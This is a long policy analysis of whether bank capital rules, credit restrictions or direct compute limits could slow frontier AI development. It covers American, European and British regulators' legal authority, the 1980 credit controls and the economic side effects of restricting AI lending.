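Global coal production was still growing when Green and Vallee wrote, despite the exit policies. Governments that want AI for economic and military reasons would have even more reason to replace any money that investors withdrew. In a related case, BlackRock regained the favour of Texas's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them, according to Bernd (2026), in *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*.

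Many people oppose data centres, but mostly because of noise, water use and electricity bills. A bank could satisfy these opponents by funding a quieter data centre somewhere else, which would not slow AI. Climate campaigners, by contrast, could ask banks to follow targets governments had accepted in the Paris Agreement.

Exit policies also take time to work. Banks published their coal policies over seven years, and the policies affected each company only when it next needed money. Such slow measures are better suited to power plants, which run for decades, than to AI models, which developers replace within months.

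#### Making a pause affordable

The indirect use of capital requirements may transfer best to AI. Oehmke and Opp say their model applies wherever a bank regulator considers both the risk of loans and who receives them. A government might hesitate to order a pause in AI development if doing so would bankrupt data-centre owners and then their lenders.

Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to AI builders and a pause would cut the value of those loans by a fifth, or $2 billion. If the bank holds capital equal to 8% of the loans, it has $800 million to absorb the loss and must draw the rest from capital meant for its other loans. A 25% requirement would give it $2.5 billion, enough to cover the loss. The higher requirement might not slow any data centre, but it would remove the fear of harming banks as a reason not to order a pause. It would do less to protect the insurers, pension funds and private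 credit funds that hold much of the debt.

### Would expensive money make AI companies riskier?

The study of brown companies suggests that higher funding costs could lead AI developers to cut safety research. Safety research resembles the cleaner equipment in the earlier example, because a developer pays for it now and may wait years for a financial benefit. Some of it never earns the developer anything, since its main benefit is preventing harm to other people. If funding costs rise to 15%, slow and uncertain projects like these are the easiest to cut.

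A developer short of money might also train fewer models. Suppose an industry carries out ten large training runs a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, for an expected 0.10 disasters a year. If higher financing costs cut the number of runs to eight but raise the risk of each to 1.3%, the expected number rises to 0.104, and the slowdown has made AI slightly more dangerous. With a fifth fewer runs, the total risk increases only if the risk of each run rises by more than a quarter.

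Nobody knows the real numbers, and AI differs from heavy industry in relevant ways. Safety testing costs far less than the compute for a frontier model, so a developer could save more by shrinking a training run than by skipping the tests. Some safety work also pays off quickly, because business customers won't use an agent that deletes their files. But a developer short of money can release a product early to bring in revenue, which a polluter can't do.

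The effect of steering capital depends largely on what a company must do to get cheaper financing. Hartzmark and Shue found that sustainable investors avoided high-emission companies even when those companies cut their emissions, so the companies gained little by improving. Hartzmark and Shue expect better results from investors who stay involved with the worst polluters and reward progress. A lender that refuses all AI loans would repeat the sustainable investors' mistake, because it would treat careful and careless developers alike.

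Berk and van Binsbergen suggest instead funding useful projects that would lose money and so would not otherwise happen. When an investor turns down a developer's new shares, someone else usually buys them. But that investor could add to developers' existing work by paying for safety research that no developer would fund on its own.

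## Do financial regulators have the authority to slow AI?

Financial regulators can make AI lending more expensive if they have good evidence that it endangers banks. They generally can't do so to slow AI, because no legislature has given them that job. The law is especially strict in the United States, where since June 2026 a rule has barred two of the three federal bank regulators from using their powers to discourage lawful businesses they dislike for political reasons. In Europe and Britain, central banks have a duty to support their governments' economic policies, but those governments mostly want more AI.

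### The case against using financial powers this way

Legislatures give central banks and bank regulators unusual independence from politicians so that they can do a few narrow jobs well. A central bank may have to raise interest rates just before an election, for example. Deciding which technologies should grow is a different kind of choice, because it makes some companies and regions richer and others poorer, and voters can't remove the regulators who make it. A regulator who slowed AI through capital requirements would also bypass the public debate and vote that a law to do the same would need.

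As chair of the Federal Reserve, Powell (2023) argued in a speech, *Panel on "Central Bank Independence and the Mandate"*, that grants of independence should be "exceedingly rare, explicit, tightly circumscribed". He warned that the Fed would weaken the case for its independence if it took on new goals, however worthy, without a clear mandate. On climate change he said, "We are not, and will not be, a 'climate policymaker.'" He thought the Fed would need "explicit congressional legislation" before it used interest rates or bank supervision to promote a greener economy.

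The same argument applies to AI. If one president's regulators restrict loans to AI companies, the next president can appoint regulators who restrict loans to wind farms. When regulators choose between industries, politicians also have more reason to take control of the regulators' other decisions, including interest rates.

Powell did leave the Fed a narrower role, saying that supervisors should make sure banks understand and manage their material risks, including financial risks from climate change. In October 2023, American regulators published principles for how large banks should manage the climate-related risks, but withdrew them two years later, after a change of president. A similar policy on AI lending could be just as short-lived.

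### What American bank law allows

#### Setting capital requirements

The Federal Reserve shares the supervision of American banks with two other agencies: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which is a Treasury bureau, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their main power over capital comes from a 1983 law that requires them to set minimum capital levels and lets them demand more from an individual bank if its circumstances call for it. Congress passed the law in response to a federal appeals court ruling earlier that year, which threw out a capital requirement for a small Texas bank because the OCC hadn't justified it well enough. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also requires the Fed to set stricter standards for the largest banks to protect financial stability.

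These laws give regulators a lot of discretion over how much capital banks need, but the purpose of that discretion is to keep banks and the financial system sound. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges have decided for themselves what an unclear law means, instead of accepting any reasonable reading by the agency.

#### Ordering a bank to stop

If a bank engages in an "unsafe or unsound practice", regulators can also order it to stop, fine it or take away its deposit insurance. Congress never defined the phrase. In 1966 a senior regulator told Congress that the phrase covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss, and some courts have used his description since.

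The OCC and the FDIC adopted a narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice" that took effect on 2 November 2026. A practice now counts only if it is imprudent and either has materially harmed the bank or is likely to harm it or cause a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. The agencies explain in the Federal Register (2026) that a merely possible harm is not enough. Some commenters on the proposal objected that supervisors would be unable to act on unlikely but very costly events. An AI catastrophe could be such an event. The Fed did not join this rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

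The new definition covers supervision of individual banks, not general rules, so a rule raising the risk weight on every bank's AI loans would not have to meet it.

### The major questions doctrine

A general rule would face a different obstacle, the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims an extraordinary power must point to "clear congressional authorization" for it. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) applied the doctrine and ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency lacked the authority to set limits on power-plant emissions based on the industry shifting from coal to gas, wind and solar power.

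A bank regulator that used risk weights to move money out of frontier AI would be doing something similar, under laws that don't mention AI. The Court also doubted that Congress would have left decisions about the electricity system to the EPA, which lacked expertise in it, and bank regulators know even less about AI models than the EPA did about power grids.

A small charge on AI loans might not raise a major question. A 150% risk weight would add about a third of a percentage point to the interest rate, which few people would call an extraordinary use of power. A 1,250% weight would stop most bank loans to AI projects, and a court would almost certainly ask where Congress had allowed that. A capital rule is therefore more likely to need a new law the more it could slow AI.

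Emergency powers would not easily overcome these limits on regulators' authority. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize the tariffs President Trump had imposed under it (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (Reason, 2026). But only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it did not have a majority (The Regulatory Review, *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, 2026).

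The emergency law lets a president block some bank transfers and loans, but only if a foreign country or its citizens have an interest in them. It would therefore be more useful against a Gulf fund's investment in OpenAI than against an American bank's loan to an American data-centre builder.

### Pressing banks to drop a customer

Regulators could try to influence banks informally, without changing any requirement. An examiner might ask a bank's managers whether they really want to lend to a company that many people consider dangerous. American regulators have less room to do this than they once did.

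Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department began in 2013, is the best-known example. To stop fraudulent merchants from taking money out of people's accounts, investigators targeted the banks that processed the payments. The FDIC had already published a list of merchant types it associated with higher risk, including payday lenders and ammunition sellers. Critics said that banks dropped lawful customers to avoid trouble. Payday lenders sued the regulators, a judge denied them a preliminary injunction in 2017, and the FDIC settled in 2019. The courts never finally decided whether the pressure was lawful.

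#### The Vullo case

In 2018 Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, was investigating insurance policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent letters urging insurers and other financial firms to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA.

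In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA's claims, if true, described a violation of free speech. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but they may not threaten those companies to punish the group's speech. To tell the difference, courts look at the official's power over the company, what the official said and how the company reacted.

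The ruling would protect an AI developer if a regulator pressed the developer's banks to punish it for lobbying against safety laws. It might not protect the developer if the regulator only wanted it to train smaller models, because training a model is not obviously speech. Developers might argue that a model's answers are speech, but a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI.

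The NRA won on the legal principle but got no money from Vullo. *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that an appeals court gave her immunity in 2025, partly because of the "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing insurance law against another company and harming the NRA's speech. In February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. An official who puts improper pressure on banks may therefore avoid damages, though a court could still order the official to stop.

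#### The fair banking order and the 2026 rule

In August 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", which directed regulators to stop using reputation risk, meaning the risk that a customer will make a bank unpopular. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said reputation risk had often served as an excuse for decisions with "nothing to do with safety and soundness".

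The OCC and the FDIC then made this policy binding on themselves. Their rule in the Federal Register (2026), in force since 9 June, bars them from criticising a bank over reputation risk. It also bars them from taking any action, such as changing a bank's capital requirement, that is designed to discourage a lawful business they or their staff dislike for political reasons.

The rule doesn't define "political reasons", so a regulator might argue that preventing an AI disaster isn't political. But the agencies also wrote that it isn't their role to "pick winners and losers among lawful businesses", and a court would probably see an attempt to slow AI as close to what they meant to forbid.

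The agencies kept their power to act on ordinary financial risks. They can still criticise a bank for having too many loans in one industry without managing the risk, even if the criticism leads the bank to lend less to that industry. This could easily apply to a bank with many loans that depend on OpenAI's rent payments.

The Fed stopped examining banks for reputation risk in June 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Developments* lists the Fed's formal rule as still a proposal. Any of the three agencies could later repeal its rule, but would have to consult the public and explain the change.

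#### Banks that refuse on their own

The 2026 rule restricts regulators, not banks, so a bank may still choose not to lend to AI companies. An OCC rule from January 2021 would have gone further by requiring the largest banks to judge customers individually by measurable financial risks instead of rejecting whole industries, but the OCC shelved it two weeks later, after a change of president. Florida adopted a similar principle in 2023. Trump's order also required regulators to look for banks that had turned away lawful businesses for political reasons. Regulators could therefore investigate a bank that announced a policy of dropping AI companies, even if no official had suggested the policy.

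### Europe and Britain

#### The European Central Bank

The ECB's main duty is to keep prices stable. The EU treaty also requires it to support the EU's general economic policies, as long as this doesn't interfere with price stability. Powell acknowledged that this second duty gives the ECB a broader mandate than the Fed's. It is also one reason the ECB could favour greener companies when it bought corporate bonds.

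The ECB's duty to support EU policy would be harder to use against AI. The treaty lists protecting the environment among the EU's aims, but it also lists promoting "scientific and technological advance" and doesn't mention AI safety. The EU has a law on risky AI and also plans to help pay for large AI computing centres, so the ECB could support EU policy just as well by making AI loans cheaper.

European judges also consider a measure's purpose. In 2015 and 2018 the EU's highest court approved the ECB's bond-buying programmes because they had a monetary purpose and were proportionate to it, even though they affected the wider economy. A measure meant mainly to slow AI would probably fail that test, but one meant to protect banks might pass even if it slowed AI as a side effect.

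National authorities may set sectoral buffers only against risks to the financial system, and they need the European Commission's permission to go above 5%. On the assumptions used earlier, a 5% buffer would raise the rate on an ordinary loan by only about 0.4 percentage points.

#### The Bank of England

The British government can change the Bank of England's priorities more easily. By law, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee must protect financial stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy. The Treasury describes that policy in a remit letter at least once a year. In March 2021, for example, the chancellor added the move to a net-zero economy to the remits for both financial stability and interest rates.

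A future chancellor could use the same kind of letter to ask the committee to consider the dangers of frontier AI. But the committee would still have to put financial stability first. The law also bars it from taking steps that it expects to do serious, lasting damage to the financial sector's ability to support economic growth. Recent governments have asked it to pay more attention to growth, and they count on AI for some of that growth.

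The committee can order higher capital requirements for loans to only three sectors: housing, commercial property and other financial firms. For loans to AI companies, it could only recommend that the bank supervisor raise the requirements, and the supervisor would have to comply or explain why not. The Treasury could add AI companies to these sectors with Parliament's approval. The committee could already act on bank loans to private credit funds, including funds that lend to AI companies, if those loans threatened financial stability.

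### Acting on credit risk with AI in mind

A regulator may act on a real danger to banks even if a different concern led the regulator to find it. Suppose an official who worries about AI catastrophes asks banks for data on their AI loans. The data show that one large bank would lose a third of its capital if two tenants stopped paying rent. The official can require that bank to hold more capital, because the official's worry about AI doesn't make the danger to the bank any smaller.

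The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2019, when it blocked a plan to ask about citizenship in the US census. The justices accepted that officials often have unstated political motives and that these alone don't make a decision unlawful. But the commerce secretary said he wanted the question to help enforce voting rights law, while the evidence showed that he had decided to add it long before any agency requested it, and that his staff had then searched for one that would. The Court found his explanation contrived.

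#### How strict a credit rule could be

One way to judge a risk weight is to ask how bad a year it prepares banks for. If a loan with a 100% weight needs capital of 8%, then:

risk weight = share of loans that default × share of each loan lost ÷ 8%

The table uses this formula with invented losses. The first row is similar to 1933, when about 15% of the low-rated companies that Moody's tracked defaulted. The last column uses the same assumptions about the cost of capital as before.

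| Loans that default in the bad year | Share of each loan lost | Risk weight needed | Added loan rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 113% | 0.1 points |
| 30% | 60% | 225% | 0.8 points |
| 53% | 60% | about 400% | 1.9 points |
| 100% | 100% | 1,250% | 7.4 points |

A regulator could reasonably prepare for an AI slump twice as bad as 1933, because so many AI loans depend on the same few companies. That would justify a risk weight of about 225%. Justifying 400% would require evidence that more than half of AI borrowers could default in one year, and 1,250% makes sense only if every borrower might default and lenders might recover nothing. Yet a weight of about 400% would be needed to match the two-point rise in interest rates in 2026, and hyperscalers kept building despite that rise. A rule justified by credit risk alone would therefore be too weak to slow the richest developers, though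 it could stop some neocloud projects.

The calculation leaves out the interest that banks earn and the money they set aside for expected losses. Including either would lower the weight a regulator could defend.

#### Evidence that would undo it

The OCC and the FDIC list three signs that an action has a hidden purpose: a poorly supported justification, different treatment of similar borrowers, and an effect so severe that a business can hardly get financial services. A higher risk weight on loans to AI data centres could show the second sign if regulators did not also raise it for gas terminals with as few customers and as much debt.

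The details of a rule could also reveal its purpose. A lender cares how long the chips will last and whether the tenant can pay. It has little reason to care whether the tenant trains a model with more or less than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's safety law. If a risk weight rose at that threshold, a judge would want to know what the threshold had to do with repayment. A genuine credit rule would also have to loosen when borrowers became safer to lend to, even if their models had become more dangerous.

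Internal documents could do the most damage to the regulator's case. If emails showed that officials had agreed to slow AI and then asked economists for a financial reason, the case would look a lot like the census case. Banks might well go to court to find such emails, since their trade groups sued the Fed in December 2024 over the stress tests it uses to set capital requirements. If the regulator lost, it could gather better evidence and try again, but AI companies would have another year or more to borrow.

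The White House might stop the rule before it reached a court. A February 2025 order requires independent agencies to submit their important rules for White House review. It exempts the Fed's decisions on interest rates but not its supervision of banks. White House review partly addresses the complaint that nobody elected the regulators, but it gives the final say to the president instead of Congress.

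### Is an AI catastrophe a financial risk?

A disaster that destroyed much of the economy would also destroy banks, so some people think financial regulators should try to prevent one. Capital rules already account for very unlikely events. The Basel formula for banks that use their own risk models is meant to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand. If AI had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the catastrophe would be ten times as likely as losses larger than the formula is meant to cover.

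But nobody can estimate that probability well. The losses would also extend beyond AI loans, so the risk would justify more capital against all lending. In a large enough catastrophe, extra capital would not save any bank.

A smaller disaster is easier to connect to particular loans. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a developer's model causes so much damage that lawsuits bankrupt it. The developer stops paying rent, its landlord defaults, and the bank loses 40% of a $1 billion loan:

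expected yearly loss = 2% × 40% × $1 billion = $8 million

That is 0.8% of the loan each year, as much as a 225% risk weight would add to the interest rate. A supervisor could properly ask whether the bank had considered this possibility, just as it might ask about lawsuits against a drug company. Landlords with careful tenants might then borrow more cheaply, but the bank would need a way to tell which developers were careful.

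### When a legislature grants the power

A law that clearly let regulators restrict AI lending for safety reasons would remove most of these objections. It would provide the authorisation the major questions doctrine requires and the legislation Powell said he would need. Regulators could state their real purpose, so nobody could accuse them of hiding it. They could also set risk weights far above what credit losses justify.

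Congress has granted similar powers before. The Credit Control Act of 1969 let the president authorise the Fed to restrict any kind of lending to fight inflation. President Carter used it in March 1980, and the Fed put limits on credit cards and other consumer loans. Borrowing fell so quickly that the Fed ended the controls that July, and the law expired in 1982.

The United States already restricts investment in AI developers, but only Chinese ones. Under Treasury rules that took effect in January 2025, Americans may not invest in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Treasury issued the rules under the president's emergency powers, and Congress wrote a similar programme into law in December 2025. The Treasury rules restrict investment based on a measure of AI capability instead of credit risk, and a bank regulator couldn't easily do the same under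 existing law.

European lawmakers have also used capital requirements to steer lending. To encourage lending to small businesses and infrastructure projects, EU law lets banks hold less capital against some of these loans. Lawmakers could raise the requirement for AI loans without changing the ECB's mandate. Changing the mandate would require a treaty change accepted by every member country.

A new law would also have to name someone to judge which developers are dangerous. Congress could model it on financial sanctions, where the Treasury decides which people and companies to list and banks must refuse to deal with them. The 2026 fair banking rule leaves those sanctions in place. Under the new law, an agency with AI expertise could list developers that had failed safety requirements, and banks, funds and insurers would have to stop lending to them. Bank supervisors would then only have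 to check that lenders followed the list.

Developers in the United States could challenge even a clear law if officials used it to punish their speech, as the NRA claimed Vullo had done. They could also demand a fair chance to contest their place on the list.

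## What are the side effects, and would direct rules on AI do better?

Cutting credit to AI would hurt savers, builders and borrowers who have nothing to do with frontier models. Much of that harm would come years before a shortage of new data centres slowed the richest developers. When the United States imposed credit controls in 1980, the economy shrank so fast that the government began easing them within eight weeks. Licences and limits on compute would target frontier development more precisely, but they need laws that Congress has not passed.

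### How much growth depends on AI

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Business investment grew at 12.7%, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4% (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). Estimates of AI's share of growth vary widely. Ramzanali cites an estimate of more than 90% for the first half of 2025, while *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts the share at about a third.

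Estimates of how much AI investment adds to GDP growth depend heavily on how they treat imports. GDP counts only domestic production, so if a company spends $100 million on servers and $60 million of that goes to foreign factories, the purchase adds $40 million to American GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from third-quarter growth as investment in computers and software added. If companies bought fewer chips, much of the loss would therefore fall on foreign factories.

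That calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs people in the United States. A 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion, a third of it for the building and power supply. If a third of that share goes to labour, at $120,000 per worker per year, cancelling the campus removes about 7,600 person-years of work. Many of these workers could find other jobs if the rest of the economy stayed healthy. Baker (2026) notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that businesses in several regions can't find enough construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since early 2025.

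### Who would lose money

#### Shareholders

Schmedders reports that companies that supply the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of share value between June and mid-November 2026. Households tend to cut their yearly spending by about three cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If Americans held all of those shares, they would spend about $126 billion less a year, or 0.4% of GDP.

A full crash would do more damage. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the IMF, estimated in 2025 that a fall as severe as the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors $15 trillion, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. If households cut their spending by three cents a year for each dollar they lost, American spending would fall by $600 billion a year, or about 2% of GDP. The economy may be unusually sensitive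 to such a fall. Real wages and salaries rose only 0.6% in the year to September 2026, and Baker thinks much of the growth in spending came from richer households whose shares had gained value.

#### Lenders and savers

Losses on AI debt would be smaller than shareholders' losses but could spread further. A 30% loss on the roughly $1 trillion outstanding would be $300 billion, far less than shareholders had already lost by November. But lenders often owe fixed sums to others. A life insurer has to pay its annuities even if a data centre it lent to fails, and a fund that has borrowed must repay its own lenders.

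Schmedders notes that the Canadian pension manager CDPQ joined a $7.5 billion loan to the neocloud CoreWeave, and that a Fidelity mutual fund held about $40 million of CoreWeave's bonds in August. Several private credit firms belong to groups that also own life insurers. Dayen (2026) points out in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that state guaranty funds pay policyholders when a life insurer fails. The funds commonly cover up to $250,000 for an annuity. Other insurers finance the funds through a levy that many states let insurers deduct from their taxes, so taxpayers bear part of the cost.

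The ECB says European insurers and pension funds have coped with market volatility so far, but it sees greater weaknesses among some other non-bank firms, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

#### Borrowers with no part in frontier AI

A loan agreement for a data centre identifies who will rent the building, but usually not what they will run there. The same site could train a frontier model, store hospital records or predict the shapes of proteins with AlphaFold. If lenders refused $50 billion of data-centre loans, and a fifth of that capacity would have gone to frontier training, they would block $40 billion of other computing to stop $10 billion of training.

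Electricity customers could lose too. Utilities plan to invest $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, partly to supply data centres. If the data centres never open, utilities may ask regulators to let them recover the cost from their other customers. Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special rates for large customers, some with exit fees for data centres that leave early.

### Could less AI borrowing help everyone else?

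Some borrowers would gain if AI companies borrowed less. *AI hyperscalers are 'reverse crowding' the Treasury* (Ma, 2026) describes the competition for investors' money that Warsh blamed for higher government bond yields. The yield on ten-year government debt rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026. Baker says most people attribute the bulk of that rise to AI spending, but he suspects it happened because investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates higher. Roytburg says bond investors usually blame the federal deficit.

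Lower interest rates would help housing most. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, and *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) attributes the decline to high mortgage rates. If weaker AI borrowing cut the rate on a new 30-year, $400,000 mortgage from 7.5% to 7%, the buyer would save about $136 a month.

Baker thinks competition for workers and equipment matters more than interest rates. Computer prices had fallen for decades, but they rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. A gradual fall in AI spending would free builders and chips for other uses. But in a panic, lenders who have just lost money on data centres may also refuse loans to housebuilders.

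### The credit controls of 1980

The United States has deliberately restricted credit in peacetime before. Consumer prices rose 13.3% during 1979, and by February 1980 companies expected the government to limit borrowing. Schreft's Richmond Fed study, *Credit Controls*, quotes a steel company's treasurer who could "smell" controls coming and hurried his bankers to agree a $50 million credit line. The Fed's chairman, Paul Volcker, had told Congress he opposed controls because people who fear losing access to credit borrow more.

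#### What the government ordered

President Carter invoked the Credit Control Act on 14 March, and the Fed announced six measures the same day.

| Measure | Whom it covered |
|---|---|
| A "voluntary" limit of 6–9% on loan growth for the year | Banks and finance companies |
| A deposit at the Fed, without interest, equal to 15% of any increase in credit-card and some other consumer lending | Banks, shops and other large consumer lenders |
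| An increase from 8% to 10% in the reserves held against new short-term borrowing | Large banks in the Federal Reserve System |
| A similar 10% reserve | Banks outside the system |
| A 15% deposit on new assets | Money market funds |
| Three percentage points of extra interest on frequent borrowing from the Fed | Banks with at least $500 million of deposits |

The Fed also asked banks to favour farmers, small businesses and people buying homes or cars, and to avoid financing takeovers and speculation. It let each bank decide how to do this.

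The 15% deposit made new consumer loans more expensive. A lender had to raise $115 for every extra $100 it lent. If money cost 16%:

extra cost = $15 × 16% = $2.40 a year per $100 lent

That is slightly more than a 400% risk weight would add to an AI loan. But the requirement applied to types of lending that made up less than 5% of all credit in the economy, and the first deposits weren't due until 22 May. In *forgotten macroeconomic history*, Kling quotes Volcker as later recalling that the Fed had expected the requirement to have no effect for some time, because card borrowing peaks around Christmas.

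#### How people reacted

Volcker said the economy "fell like a rock". People cut up their credit cards and mailed the pieces to the president as a patriotic act. Lenders also overreacted, even though the controls were temporary. A congressional survey of 96 charge cards found that issuers had stopped taking applications for 42% of them and added an annual fee to 49%.

Retail sales fell at the fastest rate in 29 years. Consumer instalment debt shrank at an annual rate of 8% in April and a record 13% in May. Unemployment rose by 1.6 percentage points over those two months, to 7.8%. Output fell at an annual rate of 8.5% from April to June, according to preliminary figures. Lending also shrank in sectors that the Fed had expressly exempted.

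A recession had already begun in January and interest rates were extremely high, so the controls didn't cause all of this. But consumer spending accounted for 79% of the shortfall in output, compared with an average of 35% in postwar recessions, which suggests that restrictions on consumer credit made the recession worse. The forecasting firm Data Resources estimated that the controls reduced employment by 300,000 person-years and car sales by 500,000 without reducing inflation.

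#### How fast it ended

The Fed dropped the extra interest on 7 May, halved most of the other requirements on 22 May and announced the end of the programme on 3 July, less than 16 weeks after it began. Borrowing and spending recovered quickly. Housing starts rose by 70% between May and September. The rate banks charged their best customers fell from 20% in April to 11% in July, then rose to 21.5% in December. Fed vice chairman Frederick Schultz admitted that the Fed had misjudged the "psychological impact" on borrowers and lenders, and was surprised again by the speed of the recovery.

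#### Would AI borrowers react the same way?

Hyperscalers probably wouldn't panic as shoppers did, because a company with a half-built campus has strong reasons to finish it, while a family can stop using its credit card overnight. Lenders are more like those shoppers. In autumn 2026, some banks became reluctant to fund AI within days of a market fall, without any order from the government. Even a weak official limit might persuade many more to stop lending for AI.

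Like the steel company, AI companies would borrow early. American regulators normally consult the public for months before changing capital requirements, which would give Amazon or Google plenty of time to sell bonds first. Smaller builders without ready buyers for their bonds would face the tighter credit.

The timing of the 1980 credit controls is a bad sign for attempts to slow AI by restricting finance. Job losses and falling share prices could appear within weeks, but refusing to fund a large campus reduces the supply of compute only about four years later. A government that gave up after 16 weeks, as in 1980, would have caused a recession and delayed new campuses by perhaps four months.

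### Why a government might rescue AI companies

The government could undo a financial brake without repealing it. If the Fed cut its policy rate, existing borrowers with floating-rate loans would pay less interest. But rate cuts did not revive telecom investment in 2001, and they don't help a company that lenders refuse at any interest rate.

A federal guarantee would directly address lenders' refusals, because a fund that has reached its limit on Google's debt could still buy a bond backed by the Treasury. If a guarantee also cut the interest rate on a $10 billion neocloud loan from 11% to 6%, the neocloud would save $500 million a year, and taxpayers would take on the risk of default.

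The government could also buy unfinished or bankrupt data centres, as Ramzanali proposes for a public cloud. This would save the equipment without necessarily bailing out its owners, though lenders would still recover part of their money.

#### What companies and officials have said

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" the financing of AI chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, promised "no federal bailout for AI", saying that other developers would replace any that failed. Later that month he warned against a reversal in AI investment, which he said would risk a recession.

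*No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from the political committee The People United, lists further signs that AI companies expect government help. It says that OpenAI asked the White House for tax credits and loans and proposed giving the government a multibillion-dollar stake in the company, and that Trump called such stakes "a beautiful thing". The letter leaves out Friar's retraction. Tax credits also differ from a rescue, because a healthy company can use them.

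Writers on both the left and the right oppose a bailout. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) tell Democrats that they could build a lasting majority by refusing one. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz (2026) reminds conservatives that the bank rescues of 2008 and 2009 helped create the Tea Party. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist companies' demands.

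Such opposition may not last through a crisis. In 2008 the House rejected the main bank rescue bill, then passed a revised version four days later. Odlyzko, the historian of railway manias, expects the Fed to pump money into the financial system if AI shares collapse. Fear of China would add to the pressure for a rescue. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Bulletin that China is less exposed to an AI crash because it concentrates on using AI in factories and public services.

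### Rules aimed at AI itself

Direct rules limit what developers do, however they fund it. Under a licensing system, a developer would need an agency's permission before starting a training run above a certain size, and the agency could refuse until the developer fixed its safeguards. Both Google and OpenAI would need a licence, even though Google can build without a loan.

#### Limits and taxes on compute

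Limiting the size of single training runs would leave most research untouched. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, estimates that developers use only about a tenth of their research and development compute on final training runs. The rest goes to experiments, which produce most improvements in methods. felipecalerof would therefore cap each company's total research compute, tax heavy use below the cap, and limit single runs as a backstop.

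A cap suits a danger that appears suddenly at some level of capability, because the government can set the cap to keep AI below that level. A tax suits harm that grows gradually, because companies can continue their most valuable work and give up the rest. Suppose a government uses both. It caps each company's research compute at 100 units and taxes each unit above 60, at a rate that rises steadily from zero to 100% of the unit's cost at the cap. A company using 80 units pays tax equal to the cost of 5 units, one using all 100 pays the cost of 20, and a start-up using 5 pays nothing. A credit squeeze, by contrast, tends to hit small companies hardest, because they usually have the least cash.

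felipecalerof would also raise a developer's cap if it showed that it could manage faster progress safely. Safety work would then earn a developer more compute.

Companies could cheat by recording research as customer use or by splitting themselves into several firms. Inspectors could compare a company's total chips with its reported customer use, and a large training run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments. American limits also wouldn't bind China. felipecalerof replies that an international agreement may become possible, or that the American lead may grow large enough for the United States to slow down alone.

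#### Moratoria and bans

A data-centre moratorium has much the same weakness as a credit restriction, because it blocks buildings regardless of their use. Unlike a credit restriction, it binds companies that can pay cash. But developers can still train on existing chips or build where no moratorium applies.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. The bill's reach depends heavily on how it defines a precursor, and the magazine Reason objected in November that it would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

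The table compares these rules with a deliberate restriction on credit. The entries are judgements, and they assume that somebody enforces each rule.

| Tool | Precision | Speed | Reversibility | Ways around it | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit restriction | Low: it hits weak borrowers, whatever they run | Months for chips, years for campuses | Easy to lift, but frightened lenders may stay away | Cash, share sales, suppliers, foreign lenders | Low at first, high once jobs and savings suffer |
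| Licences for large training runs | High, if the safety tests are good | Fast: the next run must wait | Easy: the agency grants the licence | Training abroad, or just below the threshold | High: developers would fight it |
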